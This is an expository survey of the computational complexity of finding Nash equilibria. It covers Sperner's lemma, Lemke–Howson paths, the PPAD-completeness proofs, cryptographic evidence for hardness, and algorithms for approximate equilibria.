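Sperner's lemma concerns a triangle whose corners have the colours 0, 1 and 2 and which is divided into small triangles. Each new point on a side has one of the two colours at that side's ends, and the interior points can have any of the three. The lemma states that at least one small triangle has all three colours. In the proof, every edge between a 0 and a 1 counts as a door. A three-coloured triangle has one door, and every other small triangle has two or none. Goldberg adds a strip of triangles along one side so that only one door leads in from outside. A walk that enters there and keeps going through new doors never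 has a choice of route and cannot get back out, so it must end in a three-coloured triangle. The walk passes through each door with 0 on the left and 1 on the right, which gives the path a direction.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem follows from a suitable colouring. We can describe each point of the triangle by three coordinates that are at least zero and sum to 1. Given a continuous map from the triangle to itself, we colour each point with the number of a positive coordinate that the map does not increase. Such a coordinate exists because the coordinates still sum to 1 after the map. This colouring meets Sperner's conditions, so some small triangle has all three colours. For each coordinate, this triangle has a corner where the map does not increase it. The corners are close together and the map is continuous, so the map raises that coordinate at most slightly at the other corners. The sum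 stays fixed, so no coordinate can fall by much either, and the map barely moves the corners.

The argument extends to higher dimensions with more colours. Applying it to the adjustment rule in Nash's proof gives strategies that the rule hardly changes. If the triangles are small enough, no player's regret exceeds ε. A very fine grid has exponentially many points, but circuits can calculate the colours when needed and find the next door. The walk is therefore an instance of End-of-Line.

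### The limits of following a path

Each pivot is fast, but the number of pivots can grow exponentially with the number of actions. In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed games with d actions per player in which the length of every Lemke–Howson path from the artificial point is at least proportional to 1.43ᵈ, whichever label the algorithm drops first. Dropping the first label takes 20 steps for d = 4 and 88 steps for d = 6. With 100 actions per player, even the shortest path takes about 10¹⁶ steps by their formula.

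These games have a single equilibrium, in which both players use all their actions, so support enumeration finds it immediately if it tests the full supports first. Savani and von Stengel therefore also built games with d rows and 2d columns, and shuffled the columns. In the new games, the Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long, and support enumeration has to test about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ supports on average, or roughly 70 billion for d = 50. The new games have exponentially many equilibria, but the equilibrium supports are a tiny fraction of all possible supports.

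The geometric construction behind these games works only if the payoffs are specified with high precision, as Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*. They call this "numerical brittleness" and think such games are unlikely to arise in practice.

*The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding any of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson could return from the artificial point is PSPACE-complete. This is strong evidence that no other method can always quickly find the end of a long Lemke–Howson path. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. Unlike End-of-Line, which accepts the end of any path, this problem requires the end of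 the path that leaves the starting point. It is easy to check that a string is an end, but there is no known quick way to check that it lies on the right path.

The same paper proves that it is PSPACE-complete to find the equilibrium produced by the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, a theory of which equilibrium rational players would select. The procedure starts with a simple game based on the players' prior beliefs and gradually transforms it into the real one, following the equilibrium as the game changes. The path may have to reverse direction exponentially many times.

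A related problem is to find any equilibrium with index +1. Every such equilibrium is the positive end of a directed Lemke–Howson path, where the arrows lead in but not out. The class *PPADS* contains the problems that reduce to finding an end of this kind. It includes all of PPAD, and no one has shown that the two classes are equal. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a positive-index equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPADS. This is the first equilibrium problem known to be PPADS-complete whose input is an ordinary payoff table instead of a circuit or program.

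Positive index is a natural requirement because an isolated equilibrium must have it to be stable under a broad family of learning and evolutionary processes. An isolated equilibrium has positive index exactly when it can be made unique by adding actions that are inferior replies to it. Lemke–Howson always reaches a positive-index equilibrium from the artificial point. Finding an equilibrium without requiring positive index might therefore be easier, although it is still PPAD-complete.

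### What solvers manage in practice

Randomly generated games are much easier to solve than the worst cases. Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, tested games with payoffs drawn uniformly at random. The average number of pivots grew roughly with the seventh power of the number of actions, which limited the basic algorithm to a few hundred actions per player. Individual runs varied widely. With 20 actions per player, the most common number of pivots was 2, the minimum, but some runs took more than 200.

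The first label made most of the difference. With the best choice, the average path took only about 2.8 pivots, whatever the size of the game. Codenotti and colleagues therefore tried each label for about ten pivots before moving on to the next, which gave these average times on a workstation of the period:

| Actions per player | Average time |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.17 seconds |
| 500 | 3.1 seconds |
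| 1,000 | 28 seconds |
| 1,200 | 58 seconds |

By comparison, the Lemke–Howson program in the 2007 version of Gambit, a widely used software package for solving games, failed to solve many games with more than 100 actions per player within two minutes.

The restarts are unlikely to help in games where the players' payoffs are negatively correlated but not exactly opposed. In tests with 20 actions per player, the basic algorithm took the most steps at a correlation of −0.7. Equilibria of these games tend to have larger supports than those of uniformly random games.

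The size of the supports also affects which method works best. Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham's support search, published in 2004, starts with small supports of similar size. In 2005 Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer instead expressed the problem as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each action that determines whether it must be a best response or must have probability zero. General-purpose optimisation software can search through the combinations, and a user can ask for an equilibrium with, say, the highest total payoff. According to Codenotti and colleagues, earlier experiments found that support search was fastest when equilibria had small, balanced supports and Lemke–Howson was fastest when they had medium-sized ones, but those experiments used Gambit's slower version of Lemke–Howson. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium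 Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) still lists support search, mixed-integer programming and Lemke–Howson as the exact algorithms for general two-player games in normal form, each better on some games than on others.

Finding all the equilibria takes longer, partly because there can be so many. If two players have n actions each, and both earn 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise, the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, one for each nonempty set of actions. Ickstadt and colleagues consider the 2010 program lrsNash the best method for finding all equilibria. It lists the corners of one player's labelled strategy space and looks for matching corners of the other's. A game with n actions per player has at most about 2.6ⁿ corners to check, compared with 4ⁿ pairs of supports. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses lrsNash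 with exact fractions to analyse games in which each player's action is to choose a program. Much larger games can be manageable if they have special structure. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) includes an example with 500 actions per player, where each player's payoff table has rank 2.

For more than two players, Gambit offers other methods, including one that divides the strategy space into small simplices, as in Sperner's lemma. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to find an equilibrium and clearly outperformed earlier methods with that guarantee. For each action, it multiplies the action's probability by the amount its payoff falls short of the best. At an equilibrium, all these products are zero. The algorithm repeatedly divides the strategy space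 into regions, calculates how small the largest product could be in each, and discards regions that cannot contain the best solution. If it stops early, no player's regret exceeds the largest remaining product times the largest number of actions any player has. Large games are hard to solve this way mainly because their payoff tables are too big to write down.

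## Why no fast general method for Nash equilibrium is expected

Lemke–Howson paths can be exponentially long, but that does not rule out a fast algorithm of another kind. The main reason to doubt that one exists is that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, meaning that it belongs to PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it. A fast algorithm for two-player games would therefore solve every instance of End-of-Line quickly, however long the paths.

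Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou first proved this in 2005, for games with four players. Two teams independently extended the proof to three players, and within months Chen and Deng proved it for two in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* (2005). The two-player result was unexpected because two-player games always have an equilibrium in rational numbers, which had suggested they might be easier.

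The proof turns the two circuits of an End-of-Line instance into a continuous function, then into a game with many players, and finally into a payoff table. Any equilibrium of the final game reveals the end of a path.

### From paths to a continuous function

The first stage draws the paths inside a cube, but a flat version is easier to picture. The flat version divides a square into a very fine grid and colours it black, except for thin strips that are red along one side and yellow along the other. Each string v has its own place near the bottom. An arrow from v to w becomes a strip that runs up from v's place, across, and down to w's. The three colours meet only where a strip ends, which happens only at the end of a path. The strip for the all-zeros string starts at the edge of the square, so this known end does not create a meeting point. A small circuit can calculate the colour of any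 cell, because the height of a strip's horizontal part encodes v and w, and running S and P shows whether the arrow exists.

Strips in a square sometimes have to cross, and all three colours would meet at the crossing. Goldberg describes a simple remedy in which both strips turn at the crossing and each continues along the other's route. This changes which ends belong to the same path but does not create or remove any, and End-of-Line accepts any end. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou avoid crossings in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* by using a three-dimensional cube and four colours.

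Each colour then stands for a movement. Three colours each move a point a tiny distance α along a different axis, and the fourth moves it by −α along all three. Where colours meet, the function averages their movements, which keeps it continuous. The movements can cancel only where all four colours meet, because only the fourth lowers any coordinate and each of the other three is the only one that raises its own. The function therefore has a fixed point, or even a good approximation to one, only near the end of a path.

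### Players that do arithmetic

The next stage is to build a game that computes this function. Each player has two actions, *stop* and *go*, and the probability that a player chooses *go* represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of players, called *gadgets*, carry out the arithmetic.

Suppose players x, y and z choose "go" with probabilities X, Y and Z, and we want Z to equal X + Y. We add a mediator w, who chooses "go" with probability W, and set the following payoffs.

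| | Payoff for stop | Payoff for go |
|---|---|---|
| **w** | 1 for each of x and y that goes | 1 if z goes |
| **z** | 1 if w goes | 1 if w stops |

The mediator, w, expects X + Y from stopping and Z from going. Player z expects W from stopping and 1 − W from going, so z wants to do the opposite of w. If Z were greater than X + Y, w would always go and z would always stop, so Z would be zero and could not be greater than X + Y. If Z were less than X + Y, w would always stop and z would always go, so Z would be 1, which is possible only if X + Y is more than 1. So in every equilibrium Z is X + Y, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. With X = 0.2 and Y = 0.3, for example, z and w each go half the time.

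Changing one entry in the table gives a different operation. If w earns 1 for stopping only when both x and y go, the expected payoff from stopping is XY, so Z must equal XY by the same reasoning. If w earns 1/2 for stopping when x goes, Z equals X/2. The output of one gadget can be an input to many others, because the gadget determines the payoffs of only w and z. In an approximate equilibrium, each gadget's output may be off by a small amount.

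A network of gadgets can now compute the function. Three players' probabilities represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. To find the point's cell, the network extracts the binary digits of each coordinate by comparing it with 1/2, subtracting 1/2 if the coordinate is larger, comparing what is left with 1/4, and so on. Logic gates then calculate the cell's colour. An OR gate compares the sum of two bits with 1/2, and an AND gate compares it with 3/2. More gadgets add the resulting movement to the original coordinates, and a last set makes the first three players copy the result. At any equilibrium, these players' probabilities are therefore the coordinates of a fixed point.

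### The brittle comparison

Comparing two numbers is harder than adding them. In the comparison gadget, the mediator w earns X on average for going and Y for stopping, and z again wants to do the opposite of w. If X is less than Y, w stops and z goes, so Z = 1. If X is greater than Y, Z = 0. Daskalakis and colleagues call this kind of gadget "brittle" because when X equals Y, w is indifferent and may mix in any proportion, so Z can take any value from 0 to 1.

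No choice of payoffs can fix this. Suppose a gadget always gave Z = 1 when X was below 1/2 and Z = 0 otherwise, even in a tie, and suppose x copied z. Then Z = 1 would make X = 1, which requires Z = 0, and Z = 0 would make X = 0, which requires Z = 1. The game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. With the brittle gadget, the equilibrium is X = Z = 1/2.

Ties occur when a point lies on the wall between two cells. Different colours also meet at walls, so the network is unreliable where the fixed points are. The solution is to average the movement over many nearby points. Chen and Deng use a cluster of 41 × 41 × 41 points, spaced so closely that it crosses at most one wall in each direction. At most one of the 41 layers in each direction can be too close to a wall, so the network reads at least 92% of the 68,921 points correctly. The other points may give arbitrary results.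 But if a colour were missing from the correct points, their movements would add up to at least a fifth of the maximum along some axis, and there are too few faulty points to cancel that. So whenever the average movement is close to zero, all four colours are present nearby.

### From many players to two

The game now has many players, and although its description as a graphical game is short, its full payoff table would be exponentially large. To obtain a small table, Daskalakis and colleagues have a few "lawyers" play on behalf of all the other players. A lawyer with m clients has 2m actions, each a choice of stop or go for one client. The relative weights the lawyer puts on a client's two actions represent that client's mixed strategy.

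No lawyer should represent two clients who affect each other's payoffs, or who both affect the same third player. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that three lawyers are enough to avoid such conflicts. Chen and Deng then noticed that the network never needs to multiply two variables, only a variable by a constant, so two lawyers are enough. One represents all the players who hold numbers, such as x, y and z, and the other represents all the mediators.

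In the addition gadget, the mediator earns a separate amount for each of x and y that goes, so its expected payoff is still proportional to X + Y when the first lawyer picks one client at a time. In the multiplication gadget, the mediator earns something only if x and y both go, and a lawyer who picks one client at a time can never make both go. An action's expected payoff in a two-player game is always a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities, so it cannot contain a product of two of them.

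Another problem is that a lawyer may prefer to act for the clients who earn the most. To prevent this, Chen and Deng make the lawyers play a second game at the same time. They pair each of the first lawyer's clients with one of the second's. If the lawyers choose clients from the same pair, the second lawyer pays the first a huge sum M, and otherwise neither pays. The first lawyer wants to match and the second wants to avoid a match, so if either favours a client, the other can exploit it. The gadgets add at most 1 to any payoff, which is too little to disturb this balance. If each lawyer has K clients, every client gets a total probability very close to 1/K.

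The result is an ordinary two-player payoff table that a computer can construct from the two circuits in polynomial time. Anyone with an equilibrium of the game can read off three probabilities, scale them up to get a point in the cube, and search near that point for the end of a path.

### What the theorem says

The cube in this proof has 2ⁿ cells along each side, so the players' probabilities must be accurate to more than n binary digits. The proof therefore shows only that it is hard to find an equilibrium exactly or with an exponentially small error. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng soon strengthened it to cover much larger errors. They folded the original grid back and forth into a cube with many dimensions but only a few cells along each side. This cube still has exponentially many cells, but each coordinate needs only a few digits. They also found a way to average over nearby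 points without using exponentially many of them.

Their theorem shows that finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete even when ε is only *inversely polynomial* in the size of the game, meaning one over a fixed power of the number of actions. So unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no algorithm can find ε-approximate equilibria of all two-player games in time polynomial in both the number of actions and 1/ε. Multiplicative weights is such an algorithm for zero-sum games. The theorem does not apply when ε stays fixed as games get larger.

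The result is conditional on PPAD containing hard problems, which nobody has proved. It is also about the worst case, so it implies that any fast algorithm must fail on some games, but not that it fails on many.

### Is PPAD really hard?

If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, and this could be true even if P and NP differ. A PPAD-completeness proof is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is hard than an NP-completeness proof. Goldberg adds that researchers had found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems by 2011, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones, so fewer people had tried and failed to solve them.

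Algorithms that only run the circuits S and P, without examining how they work, cannot solve End-of-Line quickly. To show this, suppose an adversary makes up the graph while the algorithm explores it. Whenever the algorithm queries a string, the adversary places it in the middle of a path, next to strings that the algorithm has not yet seen. The adversary can continue until it runs out of new strings, which takes exponentially many queries. In 1989 Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved a similar result for continuous functions. In one dimension, bisection finds a fixed point to p binary digits with about p evaluations of the function, but in two dimensions the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with p.

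However, an algorithm for End-of-Line can analyse the circuits and might find a shortcut. Goldberg argues that general circuits seem very difficult to analyse. Cryptography offers better evidence, because it aims to produce computations that no one can shortcut, even with full knowledge of how they work.

Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen gave the first such evidence in 2015. Their path consists of numbered points, each with a signature that only the holder of a secret key can calculate. The successor circuit contains the key. Given a point with a valid signature, it returns the next point and its signature, and it rejects anything else. To reach the end of the path, one must either take every step or extract the key. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen hide the key using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that no one can tell apart the scrambled versions of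 two equally long programs that do the same thing. End-of-Line also needs a predecessor circuit, which a standard technique provides by storing a few earlier points along with the current one.

In 2015 obfuscation was a very strong assumption, and later work replaced it with more familiar ones. The review of this research by Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, covers constructions based on several problems:

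- *Iterated squaring*: square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder on division by a large integer whose factors are secret. No one knows a way to skip steps without the factors.
- *Decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH)*: given a number g raised to two secret powers a and b in a suitable group, tell g raised to the power ab from a random element.
- *Learning with errors (LWE)*: recover a secret from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong.
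- *Short integer solution (SIS)*: find a combination of given vectors, with small whole-number coefficients, that equals zero modulo some integer.

Iterated squaring is the easiest to picture as a path, because each point is the square of the one before. The end of any path solves End-of-Line, so the graph must not contain other paths whose ends are easy to find. Several of the constructions therefore attach to each point a short proof that all the steps so far were correct. In 2021 Ruta Jawale and colleagues obtained such proofs by assuming that even subexponential-time algorithms cannot solve LWE. Yael Kalai, Alex Lombardi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan did the same with DDH in 2023, and Arka Rai Choudhuri used SIS in 2026.

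These constructions efficiently generate random instances that are hard to solve on average, not just in the worst case. If the assumption holds, combining them with the reduction to games would let anyone generate two-player games whose equilibria no one could find in polynomial time.

*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPAD is hard on average without any unproved assumption, in an idealised setting where everyone can query the same truly random function. It shows how to generate PPAD problems that an algorithm has almost no chance of solving with polynomially many queries. Real programs have to replace the random function with a hash function, whose code an algorithm can study, and hardness in the idealised setting does not always carry over. No one yet knows whether the existence of one-way functions, the weakest assumption in common use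 in cryptography, implies that PPAD is hard. The paper also shows that problems built from a single path, on which all the earlier constructions relied, do not have this unconditional hardness, because an algorithm with unlimited computing time can solve them in the idealised setting with only polynomially many queries.

### New attacks in 2026

Several discoveries in 2026 bear on these assumptions. LWE and SIS are problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic released a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, including some versions of LWE. The algorithm exploits extra algebraic structure that designers add to make encryption more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attacks on unstructured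 lattices, and no better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), notes that the algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with a power of the lattice's rank, a measure of how little structure it has.

The PPAD constructions use the general, unstructured forms of LWE and SIS, so the attack does not affect them. CIRG even considers some of Anthropic's other findings evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. A claimed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems posed a broader threat, but Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted it in August, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports. They proved that the algorithm itself could not work, so correcting its analysis would not help.

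It is less clear whether DDH and iterated squaring are hard. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but they said the newer post-quantum standards, which are largely based on lattices, do not share the weaknesses. Much of the older cryptography relies on problems related to DDH or factoring, and an efficient factoring algorithm would break iterated squaring. For now, lattice problems are probably the safest cryptographic grounds for believing that PPAD is hard. Breaking DDH or iterated squaring would remove some of the evidence for this belief but would not provide a fast algorithm for finding equilibria.

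### Are typical games hard?

Finding an equilibrium is usually easy in a game with random payoffs. Suppose two players have n actions each and all payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A given cell has the row player's best payoff in its column with probability 1/n, and the column player's best payoff in its row with probability 1/n. The cell is a pure equilibrium if both hold, which has probability 1/n². There are n² cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is 1. In large games, the chance of at least one pure equilibrium is about 63%. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved in 2007 that a large random game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two actions. When it does, testing small supports first finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. This fits the short Lemke–Howson runs that Codenotti and colleagues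 often saw on random games.

But real games are not random tables. *Smoothed analysis* is a compromise between the average and the worst case. An adversary chooses the payoffs, and then each payoff shifts by a small random amount. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed the method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice, even though it takes exponential time on some specially designed inputs. If a similar explanation held for games, hard games would be rare, and small random changes to their payoffs would make them easy to solve.

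Chen, Deng and Teng used their result about approximate equilibria to show that adding small random noise to a game's payoffs is not expected to make equilibria easy to find. If no payoff changes by more than σ, the expected payoff of any strategy changes by at most σ. In an equilibrium of the altered game, therefore, no player could gain more than 2σ by switching strategies in the original game. Suppose an algorithm could solve these altered games in time polynomial in their size and 1/σ. We could then find an approximate equilibrium of any game by adding noise ourselves and running the algorithm. This task is PPAD-hard when the error is inversely polynomial in the game's size, so every problem in PPAD would have a fast randomised algorithm.

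This argument covers only noise that shrinks as the game gets larger. In 2020 Shant Boodaghians, Joshua Brakensiek, Samuel Hopkins and Aviad Rubinstein proved that games can stay hard even under noise of a constant size. Their reduction builds a random zero-sum game into the payoff table to do the balancing that the high-stakes game between the lawyers did. The hard games from these reductions are therefore much more robust than those of Savani and von Stengel, which depend on very precise payoffs.

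Restricting the form of the payoff table often does not help either. For example, Goldberg describes how to turn any two-player game into a *symmetric* one, in which both players have the same actions and the same incentives. Each player chooses a role, Row or Column, and an action for that role. If both choose the same role, they earn nothing. Otherwise they receive the payoffs of the original game, with a constant added to make them all positive. In any equilibrium, the players choose different roles with positive probability, and the relative probabilities of their actions within those roles form an equilibrium of the original game.

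Finding a Nash equilibrium can be hard even in very simple games. In a *win-lose* game, every payoff is 0 or 1, and researchers showed in the mid-2000s that finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard. A game is *k-sparse* if each row and column of each player's payoff table has at most k nonzero entries. Polynomial-time algorithms for 2-sparse win-lose games date from the same period, but the best hardness result for sparse win-lose games let the number of nonzero entries per row grow with the logarithm of the number of actions. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* by proving that 3-sparse win-lose games are PPAD-hard, even when an inverse-polynomial error is allowed.

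Their proof adapts the one with the lawyers so that each row and column of the payoff tables has at most three nonzero entries. It starts from a polymatrix game whose players form two groups that interact only with each other, so two lawyers can represent them. At most two other players affect each player's payoff, which contributes at most two nonzero entries to any row or column of the lawyers' tables. The payoffs that make the lawyers treat their clients equally add only one more. These payoffs can be as large as 8, so the final steps replace each large payoff with a small arrangement of extra actions and smaller payoffs, while keeping to the limit of three.

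Other restrictions do make win-lose games easy. We can draw such a game as a network in which the actions are points and each payoff of 1 is an arrow. If we can draw it on a flat sheet without arrows crossing, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium. Batziou and colleagues also report that win-lose games with random payoffs are solvable in expected polynomial time for a wide range of probabilities. For any fixed k and ε, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of every k-sparse game, so these games are hard only if the permitted error shrinks as the games grow.

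## Approximate Nash equilibrium

For games written as payoff tables, the PPAD-completeness results cover only errors that shrink as the games grow. Many users of an equilibrium would accept a fixed error, such as 5% of the payoff range, for games of any size. Finding such an approximation takes far less than exponential time, though probably more than polynomial time if the error is small enough. The difficulty also depends on the kind of approximation.

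### Small regret, good support and closeness

As before, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player's regret exceeds ε. An *ε-well-supported* equilibrium is stricter, because every action that a player uses with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of the best action's. Suppose a player's best action gives a payoff of 1 and another gives 0. If the player chooses the worse action with probability 0.01, the regret is only 0.01, but the strategy violates the well-supported condition for every ε below 1.

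When players' regret is tiny, a simple change to their strategies produces a well-supported equilibrium with a small error. Suppose each of two players has a regret of at most ε. Each player can put a total probability of at most √ε on actions that earn over √ε less than the best one, since otherwise the regret would exceed ε. If each player moves this probability to a best response, the payoff difference between any two of the opponent's actions changes by at most 2√ε. Every action still in use is then within 3√ε of the best. For example, an ε of 0.0001 gives a 0.03-well-supported equilibrium. For an ε of 0.3, however, 3√ε is more than 1 and the method guarantees nothing, so researchers track the best results for the two conditions separately when errors are large.

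Neither condition guarantees that the strategies are near an exact equilibrium. Suppose Row can give up 0.01 of its own payoff to raise Column's from 0 to 1, and Column has no choice to make. Giving up the 0.01 is a 0.01-well-supported equilibrium, but in the only exact equilibrium Row keeps it and Column gets 0.

### Exact equilibria and FIXP

With three or more players, a game may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, as Nash's poker game does. We can build such a game from gadgets like those in the last section. Suppose one gadget makes a player's probability b equal to a², where a is another player's probability, and a second gadget makes a equal to 1 − b. Every equilibrium then satisfies a² + a = 1, so a is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

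Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class *FIXP* for such problems. It contains the problems of finding an exact fixed point of a continuous function computed by a circuit that uses addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. They proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. If the circuits can multiply only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD.

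Etessami and Yannakakis also showed that, for any fixed distance below 1/2, finding strategies in a three-player game whose probabilities are all within that distance of an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem. This problem asks whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. The sum and the given number may agree to a great many digits, and nobody has shown that the problem is even in NP. By contrast, finding strategies with small regret is in PPAD for any number of players.

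Irrational equilibria also occur in automated advertising auctions. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three models of automated bidding. In one, called throttling, each advertiser has fixed bids and a budget, and controls its spending by entering the auctions only with a certain probability. The highest bidder who enters wins and pays the second-highest bid. This rule uses only maxima and minima, but the budgets introduce division. An advertiser who spends its whole budget must enter with a probability equal to the budget divided by its expected payment when it enters, and that payment depends on how often its rivals enter. Circular relations of this kind can have irrational solutions. The simplest, x = 1/(1 + x), again gives about 0.618. Shimizu shows that such reciprocals, together with addition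 and multiplication by constants, are enough to make the problem as hard as any in FIXP.

### The sampling theorem

In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which the players use few actions. They proved this by sampling actions at random from an exact equilibrium.

Let (x, y) be an exact equilibrium of a game with n actions per player. Draw k actions independently from x, and let x̂ be the strategy that plays each action in proportion to how often it came up. Draw ŷ from y in the same way. The payoff of any of Row's actions against ŷ is then an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the action's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the average is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The same holds for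 each of Column's actions against x̂. There are 2n actions in all, so the probability that any of these payoffs is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). This is less than 1 when

k > 2 ln(4n)/ε².

For such a k, at least one possible sample gets every payoff right to within ε/2. Every action that x̂ uses is also in x, so it is a best response to y. Replacing y with ŷ lowers that action's payoff by at most ε/2 and raises any other action's payoff by at most ε/2, so no other action does better by more than ε. The sampled strategies are therefore an ε-well-supported equilibrium.

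Because the equilibrium is unknown, an algorithm cannot sample from it and instead tries every possible sample. Each player has at most nᵏ samples of size k, where k = O(log n/ε²), so testing all the pairs takes n^(O(log n/ε²)) steps, which is quasi-polynomial time for a fixed ε.

With 1,000 actions per player and an ε of 0.1, the bound requires 1,659 draws. A strategy can use at most 1,000 actions, so the theorem does not limit the size of the support in this game. With a million actions, about 3,040 draws are enough, which does limit the support, but each player then has more than 10^8,900 possible samples. Even with 1,000 actions and an ε of 1/3, where 150 draws are enough, each player has more than 10^190 possible samples.

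The theorem is more useful as a statement about complexity. It implies that if finding a 0.01-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Few researchers believe that, so showing that two-player games are hard to solve to within a fixed error probably requires something other than a proof of PPAD-hardness.

### What polynomial time can guarantee

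Polynomial-time algorithms reach errors such as 1/3 without any search through samples. In 2006 Spyros Kontogiannis, Panagiota Panagopoulou and Paul Spirakis guaranteed an error of 3/4. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reduced this to 1/2 in the same year with three steps:

1. Pick any action a for Row.
2. Find Column's best response b to a.
3. Find Row's best response c to b.

Row plays a and c with probability 1/2 each, and Column plays b. Row loses nothing when it plays c and at most 1 when it plays a, so its regret is at most 1/2. Column's action b is a best response to a and loses at most 1 against c, so Column's regret is also at most 1/2.

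No algorithm can guarantee a regret below 1/2 if the number of actions each player uses is at most roughly the logarithm of the number available. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recall an argument for this by Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi. Suppose a coin toss for each cell of a large table determines which player earns 1 and which earns 0. For any set of rows this small, there is very probably a column that beats all of them, and for any set of columns this small, a row that does the same. Each player could therefore earn 1 by switching. But their payoffs sum to 1, so one of them earns at most 1/2 and has a regret of at least 1/2.

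Later algorithms use linear programming to find strategies with larger supports. The guarantee fell to 0.382 and then 0.364, and in 2008 Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached 0.3393 by a method of descent. Their algorithm starts from any pair of strategies and tries to reduce the larger of the two regrets. A linear program finds the direction in which it falls fastest. The descent may end at a point where no small change helps although the regret is still large. The dual of the last linear program then supplies two more strategies, and mixing these with the current ones reduces the regret further. (This guarantee and the later ones based on descent also allow for an arbitrarily small extra error.)

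The record stood for about fifteen years, until Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis improved the mixing stage and reached 1/3. Both guarantees are tight. The algorithms do that badly on some games, so a more careful analysis could not lower them. Tsaknakis and Spirakis had suggested that further progress might need a radically different approach, perhaps a randomised one.

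Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, brought the guarantee below 1/3, to 0.30954, in October 2026. Their deterministic algorithm keeps the descent stage but changes how the strategies are mixed afterwards. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee. Li and Li began looking for a noticeable gap below 1/3 after Davit Gondauri wrote to them about a preprint with a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

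Their work builds on LegoNE, a system for constructing and analysing such algorithms. In LegoNE, an algorithm is a short list of steps, such as taking a best response or mixing two strategies. Each step guarantees certain inequalities between the payoffs and regrets of the strategies. The system treats these payoffs and regrets as unknown numbers and calculates the largest final regret that the inequalities allow. For the three-step algorithm above, two of the initial regrets are zero and the mixing step halves the other two, so the largest final regret is 1/2. The size of the calculation doesn't depend on the number of actions in the game, so a person or a program can test a new combination of steps quickly. LegoNE had already produced an algorithm for three players with an error of 1/2, down from the previous best of 0.6.

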